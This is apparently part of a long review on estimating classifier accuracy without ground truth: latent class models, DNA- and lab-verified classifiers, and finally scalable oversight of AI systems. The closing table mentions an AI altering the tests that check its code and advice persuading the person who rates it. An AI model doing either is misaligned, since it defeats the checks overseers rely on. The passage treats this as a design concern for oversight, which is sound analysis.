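Three measurements need only a short calculation if each is equally accurate on both classes. Let r be twice a measurement's accuracy minus one, so that r is 1 for a perfect measurement and 0 for a coin toss. With two classes, rearranging the formula for expected agreement between measurements with independent errors gives:

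2 × agreement − 1 = r of the first × r of the second

Suppose a human and a model agree on 81.5% of specimens, the human and DNA on 83.6%, and the model and DNA on 93.2%. The three products are then 0.630, 0.672 and 0.864. To find the model's r, multiply the two products that involve the model and divide by the third, which gives its square:

0.630 × 0.864 ÷ 0.672 = 0.81

The model's r is therefore 0.9 and its accuracy is 95%. The same calculation gives accuracies of 85% for the human and 98% for DNA, without requiring the true class of any specimen.

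Suppose the model learned some of its mistakes from human labels. All three true accuracies stay the same, and DNA's errors remain independent of the others. In 2,000 specimens, the model is still wrong about 100, but the human is also wrong about 65 of those, instead of the 15 expected under independence. The human and the model therefore agree on 86.5% of specimens. The table shows the formula's results for this case and for one in which DNA, instead of the model, shares the human's mistakes. This can happen when people have misnamed specimens in the reference library.

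| | Human | Model | DNA |
|---|---|---|---|
| True accuracy | 85% | 95% | 98% |
| Estimate if all errors are independent | 85% | 95% | 98% |
| Estimate if the model shares human errors | 87.7% | 98.4% | 94.6% |
| Estimate if all of DNA's errors are also human errors | 86.7% | 92.9% | 100.4% |

Shared errors make the measurements that share them look more accurate and the independent one look less accurate. In the third row, the model appears more accurate than DNA, although it makes two and a half times as many mistakes. Researchers who believed this result might start correcting DNA results with the model. The impossible accuracy above 100% in the last row shows that something is wrong, but the third row has no such sign. As with the bounds of Xu and colleagues, agreement rates alone cannot expose the problem there.

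If DNA's errors are independent of the model's and the human's, researchers can still tell which of the two is more accurate, even when the model and the human share errors. The ratio of the model's r to the human's depends only on how often each agrees with DNA, and here it is 0.864 ÷ 0.672, or 1.29. Researchers cannot trust the exact accuracies unless they also know DNA's error rate. If they know it is 2%, they can ignore the agreement between human and model and divide 0.864 by 0.96, which gives the model's correct r of 0.9.

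### When tests err together

Statisticians call these methods latent class models because the true class is latent, or hidden. Keddie, Baerenbold and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models*, simulated what happens when such a model is based on the wrong assumption about shared errors. Each simulated dataset had results from five tests on 500 patients: a culture, which grows the microbe in a laboratory, and four similar antibody tests.

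In one scenario, the antibody tests tended to miss the same infected patients. An analysis that assumed independent errors then underestimated the culture's specificity, and its 95% interval contained the true value in only 8.3% of the simulations. Some infected patients had a positive culture and four negative antibody tests. The analysis tended to classify them as healthy and their cultures as false positives, just as the formula treated DNA as wrong when it disagreed with the human and the model. When the analysis allowed for shared errors among infected patients, the interval contained the true value in 96.9% of the simulations.

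Allowing for such errors when there were none reduced precision by less than 2%. A more general model, with shared errors among both infected and healthy patients, was harder to fit and gave unreliable calculations in 3–13% of the simulations. Treating the culture as perfect was the worst choice. The estimated specificities of the antibody tests were then 10 to 20 percentage points too low, and the intervals never contained the true values. Assuming independence is therefore often a smaller mistake than assuming that the reference standard makes no errors.

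The choice also matters with real patients. Keddie and colleagues reanalyzed five tests for melioidosis, a bacterial infection, in 320 people with fever at a hospital in Thailand. The tests were a culture and four antibody tests, one of which was ELISA. All the models below assume that the culture never gives a false positive.

| Antibody tests share errors among | Sensitivity of culture (95% interval) | Specificity of ELISA (95% interval) |
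|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 61% (53–69) | 97% (93–100) |
| Infected patients | 60% (52–69) | 97% (92–100) |
| Healthy patients | 74% (59–97) | 88% (72–99) |
| Both | 67% (57–79) | 95% (82–100) |

Every row uses the same patients and test results. The last model predicted the data best, but only slightly better than the two above it, so the data are not enough to choose firmly between a sensitivity of 60% and one of 74%.

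Asselineau, Paye and colleagues (2018) had more success in narrowing down the assumptions in *Different latent class models were used and evaluated*. They studied five tests for *Campylobacter*, a common cause of diarrhea, in 623 patients from two French hospitals. Three of the tests detect the bacterium's antigens, so they might well make the same mistakes. A model that assumed the tests' errors were independent predicted that about 34 patients would test positive on all five, but 41 did. Statistical tests rejected this model and one in which all five tests shared errors. They did not reject a third model, in which only the three antigen tests shared errors, although it came close to rejection and two pairs of tests still agreed more than it predicted.

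Under the third model, the culture detected 82.1% of infections, and the best two antigen tests had sensitivities and specificities above 97%. Assuming that the culture was perfect lowered the estimated sensitivity and specificity of every other test. It also understated the share of these tests' positive results that were correct by 12 to 18 points.

Language models share errors too. In *Counting Under Disagreement*, Koomullil (2026) had three language models decide whether 651 descriptions of grants to US universities mentioned research. Three people created the reference labels by labeling the descriptions separately and then settling disagreements by discussion. All three models contradicted the reference labels on the same 3.8% of descriptions, compared with the 0.2% that independent errors would produce. Koomullil cautions that this comparison is not a test of conditional independence,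 because it pools descriptions with different true classes.

Errors in human reference labels can make models seem to share more errors than they do, and may account for some of these apparent shared errors. When Koomullil used only the first person's labels as the reference, all three models' labels differed from them on 59 descriptions instead of 25. On 47 of the 59, at least one of the other two people agreed with the models.

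A latent class model infers a hidden class by finding whichever division of the items best explains the answers, and Asselineau and colleagues warn that this class may be a related condition instead of the one researchers had in mind. If four models have all learned from human labels to call pale wolves dogs, the hidden class will probably be "looks like a dog".

### Estimates without correct labels

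Recent methods try to weaken the independence assumption. In *Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels*, Egami and Shin (2026) combine at least three imperfect measurements, typically labels from different language models. They assume the errors are independent among items with the same true class and the same observed features, such as a text's length, language or difficulty. Two models may therefore both do badly on long texts if the analysis accounts for length. Errors with an unrecorded common cause, such as a misleading phrase in all the models' training data, still violate the assumption.

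Labels from two versions of GPT can share errors if researchers treat them as one group, but there must be at least three groups, and the errors in each must be independent of the errors in the others. Human labelers can form a useful group even if they are less accurate than the models, provided they don't see the models' answers. A human, five image classifiers trained on that human's labels, and DNA count as two groups at most.

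The method is meant to study how a label relates to something else, such as whether officials report a complaint to their superiors, but to do this it has to estimate each measurement's error rates. In simulations based on 12,973 political advertisements, where the errors were independent by design, the 95% intervals contained the true value 94.8% of the time with three labels per advertisement. Treating the majority vote of the same labels as the truth reduced that figure to 1.8%.

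A test on real data went less well. Egami and Shin used three language models to identify which of 1,412 online complaints in China accused prefecture officials of wrongdoing. They estimated the association between such accusations and reporting at −0.84, fairly close to the −1.04 from expert labels. Estimates from each model's labels alone ranged from −1.87 to −0.39. But across repeated resampling, the intervals contained the expert figure only 86.2% of the time. Shared errors are one possible reason, since two of the three models were GPT models, which Egami and Shin recommend putting in one group.

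With only three yes-or-no labels, researchers cannot tell from the data whether this is the reason. Adding a fourth allows a partial check. Four labels give 15 observed numbers for estimating nine unknowns, and the six extra numbers will usually fail to fit if the errors are not independent. Researchers can also leave out one measurement at a time and see whether the estimates change by more than chance would explain. Passing these checks does not prove independence, because the data can still fit when some errors are shared, such as when all the measurements are wrong on the same items.

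A small sample with known true classes allows a more direct check of whether the tests' errors are independent. If they are, the share of true pests that two tests both miss, for example, should equal the product of the shares that each misses. Egami and Shin point out that a small sample may fail to detect a real violation. They therefore suggest also using the known cases to correct the estimate with design-based supervised learning, which does not depend on independent errors.

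Hanada and Futami apply latent class models to a different question, which is whether a classifier's stated probabilities are right. A classifier is well calibrated if, for example, 80% of the items to which it gives an 80% chance of being pests really are pests. Errors in the labels distort this comparison. Suppose annotators detect 90% of pests and wrongly call 10% of other caterpillars pests. Of 1,000 caterpillars that a well-calibrated classifier rates at 80%, they will label 720 + 20 = 740 as pests, and the classifier will seem overconfident. Replacing each label with a corrected value removes the distortion on average:

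corrected value = (label − false-alarm rate) ÷ (sensitivity − false-alarm rate)

Here the label is 1 for "pest" and 0 otherwise, and the average becomes (0.74 − 0.10) ÷ 0.80 = 80%. When the error rates are unknown, Hanada and Futami estimate them from three or more annotators with Dawid and Skene's model. With only two annotators, they use Hui and Walter's approach, taking the items the classifier rates high as one population and those it rates low as the other.

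The correction made a large difference on a dataset of people's incomes with artificially added label errors. The classifiers' probabilities were off by 6.6 points on average. Adjusting them to match the noisy labels increased this to 9.2 points, while adjusting them to the corrected values reduced it to 0.8. A second test used photographs of animals and vehicles with real human labels. Adjusting to the raw labels seemed to reduce the error from 2.8 points to 0.5 when measured against the same kind of labels, but it made the probabilities worse when measured against the dataset's reference labels.

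The method assumes that annotators err equally often on all items of the same true class, whatever probability the classifier gives them. This is often doubtful, because some items, such as blurred photographs, are hard for both people and classifiers. With three or more annotators, researchers could partly check the assumption by estimating error rates separately for items to which the classifier gives high and low probabilities. This check would still assume that the annotators' errors are independent.

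### Bounds without independence

Another approach is to give up on an exact answer. In *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts*, Chen, Rambachan and Tamer (2026) allow language models to share errors in any way. They prove that, given only the models' answers, the positive class could then make up any share of cases from 0% to 100%, because the models might give the same answers regardless of the truth.

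Outside evidence of a model's accuracy narrows the possible range for the share of positive items. If the model flags a share w of all items and detects at least a share a of the positives, then at most w ÷ a of the items can be positive. If it also clears at least a share b of the negatives, at least (w + b − 1) ÷ b must be positive. In a test on 1,000 texts, GPT-4 flagged 56.2% as toxic, with a sensitivity of 79.5% and a specificity of 87.1%. These figures put the share of toxic texts between 49.7% and 70.7%, and the true share was 65.0%. Allowing for uncertainty in GPT-4's measured accuracy widens the range to between 46.8% and 74.4%.

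These bounds concern the share of positives, but equally simple reasoning works for a classifier's accuracy. Suppose that DNA misidentifies at most a share ε of the specimens. Replacing those wrong names with the right ones could raise or lower the classifier's score by ε at most, so:

agreement with DNA − ε ≤ true accuracy ≤ agreement with DNA + ε

In the example with three measurements, DNA's error rate ε is 2%. The model agrees with DNA on 93.2% of specimens, so its accuracy is between 91.2% and 95.2%. The human agrees with DNA on 83.6%, so the human's accuracy is between 81.6% and 85.6%. Apart from sampling error, the model is therefore at least 5.6 points more accurate than the human, even if DNA shares errors with either of them. The model is more accurate as long as DNA is wrong about fewer than 4.8% of the specimens, half the gap between the two agreement rates.

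This approach requires a trustworthy upper limit on DNA's error rate, which researchers cannot get from the three sets of answers. They would have to re-examine a random sample of the specimens with another method, such as sequencing nuclear genes. If the limit turned out to be 6%, they could rule out that the human was as good as the model only by making some assumption about which errors the measurements share.

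## Classifiers tested against DNA and laboratory results

A classifier exceeds its labelers if it learns from their labels and then proves more accurate than they are when both are checked against other evidence of the true classes. Researchers have checked many classifiers against DNA, laboratory tests and similar evidence, but most of those classifiers had also learned from labels of that quality. Their results can show that a photograph contains information people can't read from it, but not that a classifier has overcome its labelers' mistakes. Some classifiers may also have scored well by recognizing where a specimen came from instead of what it was.

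### Experts with photographs and experts with specimens

Environmental agencies commonly measure water quality by the insects and other small animals on river and lake beds, which they have to identify in large numbers. *Human experts vs. machines in taxa recognition* (Ärje, Raitoharju and colleagues, 2017) compared people with neural networks at this task. The study treated identifications made by groups of taxonomists as the truth and did not use DNA.

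In 2016, the Finnish Environment Institute sent ten professional and semi-professional identifiers 50 specimens each to examine under a microscope. The researchers also dropped 9,631 animals one by one into a small container of alcohol, where two cameras photographed each animal as it sank. From these photographs they assembled ten test sets with the same mix of species and other groups as the ten parcels of specimens. Three of the identifiers each agreed to identify one set using only the photographs.

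| | What they examined | Names to choose from | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten participants | Specimens under a microscope | Almost 300 | 6.1% |
| Best network | Photographs | 39 | 11.4% |
| Three participants | The same kind of photographs | 39 | 55.3% |

The network made far fewer errors than experts who had the photographs, but nearly twice as many as experts who had the animals. The first comparison is the relevant one for someone who has only a phone picture of an insect. A monitoring laboratory must have the animal to drop it into the alcohol, so it could instead give it to an expert with a microscope. That laboratory has to weigh the network's speed against its higher error rate, 11.4% compared with 6.1% for the experts.

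The network's advantage on photographs is also smaller than the error rates suggest (11.4% for the network, 55.3% for the three experts), though it was probably still better at reading them. The experts left 29 of their 137 animals unnamed. For another 47, they either gave a wrong name or stopped at a higher rank than the test required, and the published totals combine the two. They therefore misnamed at most 34% of the animals, and whenever they named an order, it was correct. The network had to give a full answer every time. The experts had also never practiced on these photographs, the smallest of which measured only 32 by 20 pixels, while the network had trained on hundreds of thousands of them.

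The comparison with specimens instead unfairly favored the network, which had a much shorter list of possible answers than the participants. Some participants mistook the caddisfly *Rhyacophila nubila* for *R. fasciata*, which the network could not do because *R. fasciata* was not among its 39 classes.

The network used a design from 2012, and a current one would probably make fewer errors. The original network's error rate fell to 7.8% on larger test sets in which common groups appeared more often, so the mix of specimens matters a lot. But as in Valan and colleagues' test of *Oxythyrea* beetles, no improvement could have shown that the network was better than the people whose labels were treated as correct.

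Researchers can give people and a model the same information to test which gets more out of a photograph, or give each the information they would normally have to test which would do the job better. Both comparisons are legitimate, but a claim that a model is "better than experts" is hard to interpret without knowing which one the researchers used.

### Mosquitoes from sixteen colonies

The *Anopheles gambiae* complex, a group of mosquitoes that includes the main carriers of malaria in Africa, contains several cryptic species, so taxonomists cannot determine the correct species labels by eye. Health programs identify them with PCR-based DNA tests.

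Couret, Moreira and colleagues (2020), in *Delimiting cryptic morphological variation among human malaria vector species*, avoided testing each mosquito by using laboratory colonies at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, where staff confirm the species and strain of each colony every five generations. They took one picture each of 1,709 mosquitoes from 15 species, four of them in the complex. They trained a network on 70% of the pictures, used 15% to choose the settings and tested the network on the remaining 263.

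The network classified 255 of these (96.96%) correctly. Of the 75 test mosquitoes from the complex, it classified 70 correctly and mistook two for another member of the complex. The labels were probably about as reliable as individual DNA tests would have been, and no entomologist could match this score by eye.

The design is weak because the mosquitoes of each species except *An. gambiae* came from a single colony. Mosquitoes from one colony are inbred and grow up under the same conditions, so they may share features that have nothing to do with their species. A network that had learned to recognize colonies rather than species would get the same score.

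Two of the team's own results suggest that the network did learn colonies, at least in part. The team had frozen some *An. stephensi* from one colony, dried others and treated the two as separate classes. The network never confused them in 33 test pictures, so it could use differences that were unrelated to species. It also never confused the two strains of *An. gambiae*, one from Kenya and one from Gambia. When the researchers compared the features that the network had extracted from the pictures, the Gambian strain was closer to two other species than to the Kenyan strain of its own species. (The Gambian strain is an unusually variable mixture, which may explain part of this.)

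Couret and colleagues describe their work as a proof of concept and warn against using a network trained on dried museum specimens to identify fresh mosquitoes. A stronger test would hold back whole colonies from training. If a network trained only on the Kenyan strain still classified the Gambian strain as *An. gambiae*, it would have learned features of the species rather than of one colony. The sample size for this test is the number of colonies per species, which is one or two regardless of how many mosquitoes the team photographed.

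### Shortcuts that DNA cannot expose

In machine learning, a shortcut is a feature that predicts the labels in one dataset but has no reliable connection to the classes. An independent channel does not protect against shortcuts. If Couret and colleagues had tested the DNA of all 263 mosquitoes, they would almost certainly have confirmed the labels, and the score would have stayed the same. DNA can show that an answer is right, but a network that recognizes colonies also gives right answers until someone tests it on a mosquito from a different colony.

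A random split of photographs can create an even simpler shortcut. In *Preliminary Development of Global–Local Balanced Vision Transformer Deep Learning with DNA Barcoding*, Ma, Niu and colleagues (2025) built a classifier for corpse-feeding flies, which forensic scientists use to estimate the time of death. They confirmed the species of their new specimens by appearance and DNA barcode. But they photographed each fly from several angles and divided the pictures at random, so pictures of the same fly could end up in both the training and test sets. The classifier could get some answers right by recognizing individual flies.

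The usual remedy is to split the data by whatever might provide the shortcut. All pictures of one fly, or all specimens from one colony, collection site or hospital, go together into either the training set or the test set. The same rule applies to sampling clustered items, but here it affects the score as well as the margin of error.

#### Snails from thirty-one sites

Vetter, Ahsan and colleagues trained models on 697 freshwater snails from 20 species of the Balkan genus *Radomaniola* (*Speeding up taxonomy in the digital age*, September 2026). The shells are 2 to 4 mm long, and the species look so similar that taxonomists tell them apart mainly by DNA and fine details of anatomy.

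The team typically sequenced one to three snails from each population, and taxonomists dissected about half of all the snails to confirm the species. The team labeled the remaining snails with the species identified for their population. This is reasonable because the team found only one species at each of the 31 sites, but it also means that a snail's site is enough to determine its label.

Vetter and colleagues tested whether a snail's species could be identified from its collection site alone. They gave a simple program the coordinates, temperature, elevation and rainfall of each site, and it identified the species correctly every time. They therefore removed these data. They also removed the backgrounds from the photographs and standardized the size and angle of the shells, since these differed between sites. The models still received the photograph, six shell measurements, and the country,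 freshwater region and type of rock.

Taxonomists can legitimately use location as evidence because they know which species live in which region, but location becomes a shortcut when it is precise enough to identify a single spring.

The best model reached an F1 score of 0.93, averaged over the species, when the test snails came from sites that also appeared in the training data. It had also trained on the test snails' photographs, but not their labels. The team then held six sites out of training, with 55 snails from five species. A version trained only on labeled snails fell from 0.86 on familiar sites to 0.14 on the new ones, and the best version reached only 0.16. The best version's top three guesses included the right species for 82% of the snails, so it might help a taxonomist narrow down the possibilities.

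Vetter and colleagues argue that the models did learn, and that they grouped the snails by site because the shells vary by site. Snails of one species from two springs can look as different as snails of two species. This explanation is plausible, since the team had removed the most obvious clues about location. But a model's score at familiar sites is very weak evidence of its accuracy at a new one, whether the model relies on lighting or on real differences between local populations. If the mosquito colonies differ in the same way, the score of 96.96% has the same limitation.

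The models' performance recovered quickly when Vetter and colleagues added two or three labeled snails from a new site to the training data. But each site had only one species, so a model could succeed by recognizing the snails from that site, and a taxonomist who had identified three of them could make a good guess about the rest without a model. This makes the result less impressive than it sounds, though Vetter and colleagues see it as the most encouraging one for practical use.

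#### Mosquitoes from traps

Research on mosquitoes has also moved away from colonies. In *Mosquito species identification using convolutional neural networks with a multitiered ensemble model*, Goodwin, Padmanabhan and colleagues (2021) objected that colonies can lose traits that vary in the wild, and that colony mosquitoes are in perfect condition, while trapped ones have often lost legs and scales. Their collection contained 2,696 mosquitoes from 67 species, and 86.4% of the mosquitoes were wild. DNA provided the species names for 53.1% of them, and experts identified the rest under a microscope.

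Their network identified 16 species with 97.04% accuracy, almost the same as in the colony study. However, Goodwin and colleagues treated the whole *An. gambiae* complex as one class, and did the same with several other groups of very similar species. Their result is good evidence that a network can identify damaged mosquitoes from the field, but not that it can separate cryptic species among them.

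The researchers also tested the system on a harder task. Traps catch species that a network has never seen, and when the system had to set these aside before identifying the rest, its overall accuracy fell to 89.07%. It wrongly rejected about one in five pictures of the species it knew and accepted about one in five pictures of species that no part of the system had trained on. A comparison with experts would need to count such errors, because a competent expert can tell when a mosquito doesn't belong to any of the local species.

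A separate accuracy figure for the mosquitoes identified by DNA would be especially useful, because experts labeled the others and a network may share some of their mistakes.

### A DNA test set for fungi

Neither group of mosquito researchers compared a network with the people who had labeled its training data. *FungiTastic* (Picek, Janoušková and colleagues, 2024) comes closer to making this possible. It contains about 350,000 observations from the Atlas of Danish Fungi, to which members of the public submit photographs. Experts identified the species. The main test set uses the experts' names for 48,378 observations from 2,336 species, and a second test set has 2,041 observations from 725 species whose names are supported by DNA sequences.

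The best model agreed with the experts on 75.3% of the main test set. Picek and colleagues give no scores for the DNA set, so their results do not show whether more reliable labels would raise or lower this figure.

Comparing scores on the main set and the DNA set directly would be misleading. The main set has about 21 observations per species and the DNA set has fewer than three, so the DNA set gives much more weight to rare species, which models classify poorly. The best model's F1 score averaged 44.5% when every species counted equally, far below its accuracy of 75.3%. The model would therefore probably score lower on the DNA set even if all the labels in both sets were correct. Mycologists also have more reason to sequence a puzzling mushroom than an obvious one, which would make the DNA set even harder.

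On a subset of six genera from the same dataset, one model's accuracy rose by 3.6 percentage points when the researchers also gave it the habitat, the month and the material on which the fungus was growing. An expert who finds a mushroom knows all of this and can also smell it, cut it open or examine its spores. Anyone who uses the DNA set to compare models with experts will need to record which of this information the experts used.

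### Tumor slides and laboratory tests

Medicine has far more studies of this kind, many of them about a property of tumors called microsatellite instability. Microsatellites are stretches of DNA in which a short sequence repeats many times. If a tumor has lost the ability to repair certain copying errors, these repeats change in length. Between 5% and 20% of colorectal cancers have this instability, and patients with such tumors respond better to some immunotherapies.

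Laboratories can detect the instability by using PCR to measure the changed lengths, or by staining the tissue with antibodies against the repair proteins to see whether any are missing. A neural network instead examines the ordinary stained slide that pathologists use to diagnose the cancer. Its training labels come from the laboratory tests, not from pathologists' opinions.

A team led by Jakob Kather published the first such network in 2019. According to Li, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of deep learning for MSI-H in colorectal cancer*, European regulators approved the first commercial product for routine use in 2022. Loukopoulou, Koliarakis and Tsiaoussis (2026), in *Next-Generation Biomarkers and Artificial Intelligence in Colorectal Cancer*, cite an analysis that pooled 30 studies and found a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 86%.

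If 150 of 1,000 tumors are unstable, a network with these rates would find 135, miss 15 and wrongly flag 119 stable ones. A hospital could then send only the 254 flagged tumors for laboratory testing, if it were willing to miss the 15. Networks with this accuracy are therefore better suited to deciding who needs the laboratory test than to replacing it.

#### Results from other hospitals

Li and colleagues pooled 19 studies. In tests on patients from the same source as the training data, the sensitivity was 88% and the specificity 86%. In tests on patients from elsewhere, the sensitivity was 93%, but the specificity was only 71%, which would mean about 250 false alarms among the 1,000 tumors. The studies varied so much that this difference was not statistically significant.

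Li and colleagues attribute the lower specificity to overfitting and to differences between hospitals in staining and image quality. Another partial explanation may be that the network's cut-off between "stable" and "unstable" does not suit a new hospital. This could lower specificity while raising sensitivity, as happened here. It would leave the AUC almost unchanged, because the AUC does not depend on a cut-off. It is the probability that the network gives a higher score to a random unstable tumor than to a random stable one. The pooled AUC was 0.94 for familiar sources and 0.92 for new ones. If this explanation is right, hospitals could recover much of the specificity by adjusting the cut-off on their own patients.

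The drop is much smaller than for the snails, which suggests that these networks rely mainly on the tumors themselves. Loukopoulou and colleagues also report that the features behind the predictions include immune cells, debris and dead tissue, which fit what biologists know about unstable tumors. Recent results are better than the pooled ones. The network in *Deepath-MSI* (2025), developed with 5,070 slides from seven patient groups, had a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 91% in a test intended to represent ordinary clinical use.

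#### A reference test that changes between studies

Studies use different laboratory tests to establish the truth, but pooling their figures treats those tests as equivalent. Of the 17 studies reviewed in *Artificial Intelligence in Predicting Microsatellite Instability and KRAS, BRAF Mutations* (Guitton, Allaume and colleagues, 2023), eight used PCR, five used antibody staining, three used both and one used DNA sequencing. Thoroughness varied even when the method was the same. One large group of patients had a PCR test of three microsatellites instead of the usual five, and two groups had staining for only two of the four repair proteins.

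In *Artificial Intelligence for Predicting Microsatellite Instability From Haematoxylin and Eosin-Stained Histopathology*, Kanani, Salot and Nagda (2026) reviewed 82 studies and found a median AUC of 0.895. They did not pool sensitivity and specificity, partly because the reference tests and reporting differed too much and many studies lacked the necessary counts. That caution seems sensible. An obvious flaw in the review is that its stated search period ends five months after its publication.

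Errors in the reference test can make a perfect network seem inaccurate. Suppose such a network classifies the same 1,000 tumors. If the laboratory wrongly calls ten of the 850 stable tumors unstable, the network will seem to have missed ten of 160 unstable tumors, for an apparent sensitivity of 94%. If the laboratory instead misses ten of the 150 unstable tumors, the network will seem to have raised ten false alarms among 860 stable tumors, for an apparent specificity of almost 99%. The same number of laboratory errors affects sensitivity much more because unstable tumors are less common.

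Differences between laboratory tests could therefore explain several points of sensitivity, but not a specificity of 71%. Li and colleagues found that sensitivity on familiar sources was 79% in studies that used only PCR as the reference test and 91% in the others. This comparison rests on eight sets of patients that also differed in other ways, so the laboratory test may not have caused the difference in sensitivity.

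PCR and antibody staining usually agree. Guitton and colleagues suggest that a network could help as a third test when they don't. This is risky if the network was trained on results from one of the tests, because it may have learned that test's systematic errors and would then tend to agree with it. Poor tissue preservation is another problem because it can damage both the proteins and the DNA, and might also spoil the slide.

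To show that a network is more accurate than PCR, researchers would need further evidence, such as sequences from a larger part of the tumor's DNA. Patients' responses to immunotherapy would also help, although many other factors influence those responses.

### Patients' pain and radiologists' grades

Another way to go beyond human labels is to train a network on patients' own reports, as Pierson, Cutler and colleagues (2021) did with knee X-rays in *An algorithmic approach to reducing unexplained pain disparities in underserved populations*. Radiologists grade the severity of knee arthritis on a standard scale, but some groups of patients, including Black patients in the United States, report more pain than others whose X-rays have the same grade. The extra pain may have causes outside the knee, or the grades may leave out some of the damage.

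The researchers trained a network to predict patients' pain scores from their X-rays, without using the radiologists' grades as labels. Among patients outside the training data, the radiologists' grades accounted for 9% of the racial difference in pain, while the network's predictions accounted for 43%. The results were similar for patients with lower incomes or less education. Training on a diverse set of patients was important to this success.

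This is strong evidence that X-rays contain information about pain that the standard grades omit. Training the network to reproduce the grades would have done little to make it use that information. But the comparison does not show that the network was better than radiologists at their own task, because the network was trained to predict pain, which is what the test measured. The radiologists' grades describe visible signs of arthritis, and nobody had asked them to predict how much a knee would hurt.

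Pain scores are also an imperfect measure of damage, because two people with the same injury may report different amounts of pain. But unlike a second radiologist's opinion, a patient's report of pain does not depend on reading the X-ray, so it cannot repeat the first radiologist's mistake in reading it.

### Better than the labelers, or trained on better labels

None of these studies shows a classifier learning from human labels and then outperforming the people who made them. The mosquito colony, snail and tumor slide studies trained models on better labels than anyone could have produced from the pictures. The knee study used a different kind of label, better suited to predicting pain. Goodwin and colleagues used a mixture of DNA and expert identifications, and did not compare their network with the experts. In the study of aquatic animals, the network outperformed three experts on photographs,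 but those experts had not supplied its labels. The taxonomists who had supplied the labels also decided what counted as correct.

Training on better labels is often the more practical choice. A hospital that wants to detect unstable tumors has no reason to train a network on pathologists' guesses when PCR results are available. But the success of a network trained on PCR results doesn't show whether one trained on the guesses would have overcome the pathologists' mistakes.

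There is still little direct evidence that classifiers can outperform their labelers by correcting the labelers' errors. Valan and colleagues' classifier of beetle families avoided four of its labelers' mistakes but made far more of its own. The correct names came from people checking a second time, not from DNA.

The fungi could provide a proper test, because most of the training labels come from experts and the DNA set offers a second channel. Researchers would need the names experts gave those 2,041 observations before they were sequenced, if the Atlas has kept those names. They could then score both the experts and a model against the DNA. They would have to exclude observations with DNA-based names from the training data, so that the model learned only from people. They would also have to exclude species that share a barcode with others, or report them separately.

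The set's 2,041 observations are enough to be informative. If exactly one of the two were right on 14% of them, there would be an 80% chance of detecting a difference in accuracy of about 2.3 percentage points. The result would apply only to the kinds of fungi that mycologists choose to sequence. Extending it to the whole Atlas would require sequencing a random sample of ordinary fungi too.

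## Which judgements of AI systems have an independent channel

A classifier's accuracy on fungi can be tested because a mushroom belongs to a species whatever anyone calls it, and its DNA can usually show which one. Some other judgements by AI systems can also be checked independently. A program can check a proof, and the result of an election shows whether a prediction was right. But many questions that people ask AI systems have no such independent check. If a system recommends a career, for example, there may never be a way to find out whether it was right.

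This matters most when the system is more capable than the people checking it. Scalable oversight is the supervision of systems whose answers people can't reliably judge. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov et al., 2023) gives the example of a model that writes a million lines of complicated code, too much for anyone to reliably tell whether it is safe to run. Most proposed methods try to help people judge the answers. Two copies of a model may argue for opposite answers, one model may criticize another's work, or a model may split a problem into parts that a person can check.

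*Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) tested two simple methods of this kind and found no overall advantage for either. In one study, 192 people discussed difficult questions with GPT-4, which they knew was usually right. Reading its arguments for both answers before the discussion helped people when GPT-4 was wrong, but did not improve their results overall. In the other study, people checked GPT-4's answers by searching online, and became more confident in them even when the answers were wrong.

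An earlier experiment by Bowman and colleagues had looked more promising, because people working with a chatbot outperformed both the chatbot alone and people without it. Recchia and colleagues reanalyzed the data and concluded that people probably did well partly because they had knowledge the model lacked. They could use it to answer some questions themselves and accept the model's answers to the rest. This knowledge served as a second channel, but it becomes less useful as models improve.

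### Sorting tasks by the available check

*Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni et al., 2026) ranks ways of checking an AI system's scientific claims by whether passing the check means the claim is true and how easily the system could pass without being right. Formal proof checkers come first, followed by running code on tests, physical measurements and simulations, and cited sources. Trained models' scores, human experts' judgements and agreement among AI systems come lower, and a model's opinion of its own work comes last. Most research by AI agents relies on checks in the lower half of the list.

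The order is debatable in places. A model trained to predict experts' ratings can repeat the experts' errors and add its own, so it is odd to rank it above the experts. But the top and bottom of the list fit the five conditions for a good channel:

| Condition | Formal proof | Code with tests | Forecast | Open-ended advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measures the right property | Only if the formal statement is right | Only for the inputs tried | Yes, if the question is precise | No agreed property |
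| Errors have different causes | Yes | Yes, if someone else wrote the tests | Yes | Doubtful |
| Read without knowing the answer | Not needed, since a program decides | Not needed, since a program decides | Possible | Rarely, since raters read the advice |
| Out of the system's reach | Yes, if people control the statement | Only if the system can't alter the tests | Mostly | No, since advice can persuade the rater |
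| Works on ordinary items | Only where people can state the claim formally | For much software | Only for questions that events settle soon | No |

### Formal proof

A proof assistant, such as Lean, is a program for writing proofs in a formal language. Its core, the kernel, checks that every step follows from the axioms and earlier steps, and confident wording doesn't affect the result. In one respect this check is a better channel than a DNA barcode, because it doesn't depend on a library of names that people supplied.

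However, the kernel checks the proof only against the formal statement, which may not match what the mathematician meant. Suppose someone wants a proof that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by two. An AI system translates this as "beyond any number, there are primes *p* and *q* that differ by at most two". That is easy to prove, because *p* and *q* can be the same prime. The kernel would rightly accept the proof, but the original question would still be open.

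Ding and colleagues therefore grade the proof and the translation separately. The proof gets the highest grade, while the translation may rest only on a model's opinion. The human task is still much easier, since a person can read a short statement and its definitions instead of a thousand-page proof. That person should write the statement or check it carefully, especially if the same system proposed the statement and wrote the proof.

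### Forecasts

Forecasts can be scored against what happens, without anyone judging the reasoning behind them. The forecasting platform Metaculus compares AI systems with professional forecasters this way. In the summer 2026 season, a team of ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by an average of 0.26 points per question (Wilson, 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*). The professionals had led by 20.03 points in the second quarter of 2025 and by 1.25 in spring 2026.

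The summer result is a statistical tie. If the teams were equally good, a gap at least this large would occur about 94% of the time. But the test was too imprecise to show that they are equal. The reported figures imply a standard error of about three points, so a true lead of about six points for either team would also fit the data.

Wilson also ranked the forecasters individually, and professionals took the top four places. A team of all 274 bots trailed the professionals by 12.08 points, far more than the ten best bots did. Weaker bots may have made the team's average forecast less accurate, and averaging cannot remove errors that most of the bots share. *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that models have likely matched people with exceptional forecasting records on another test, which relies on human forecasts collected in 2024.

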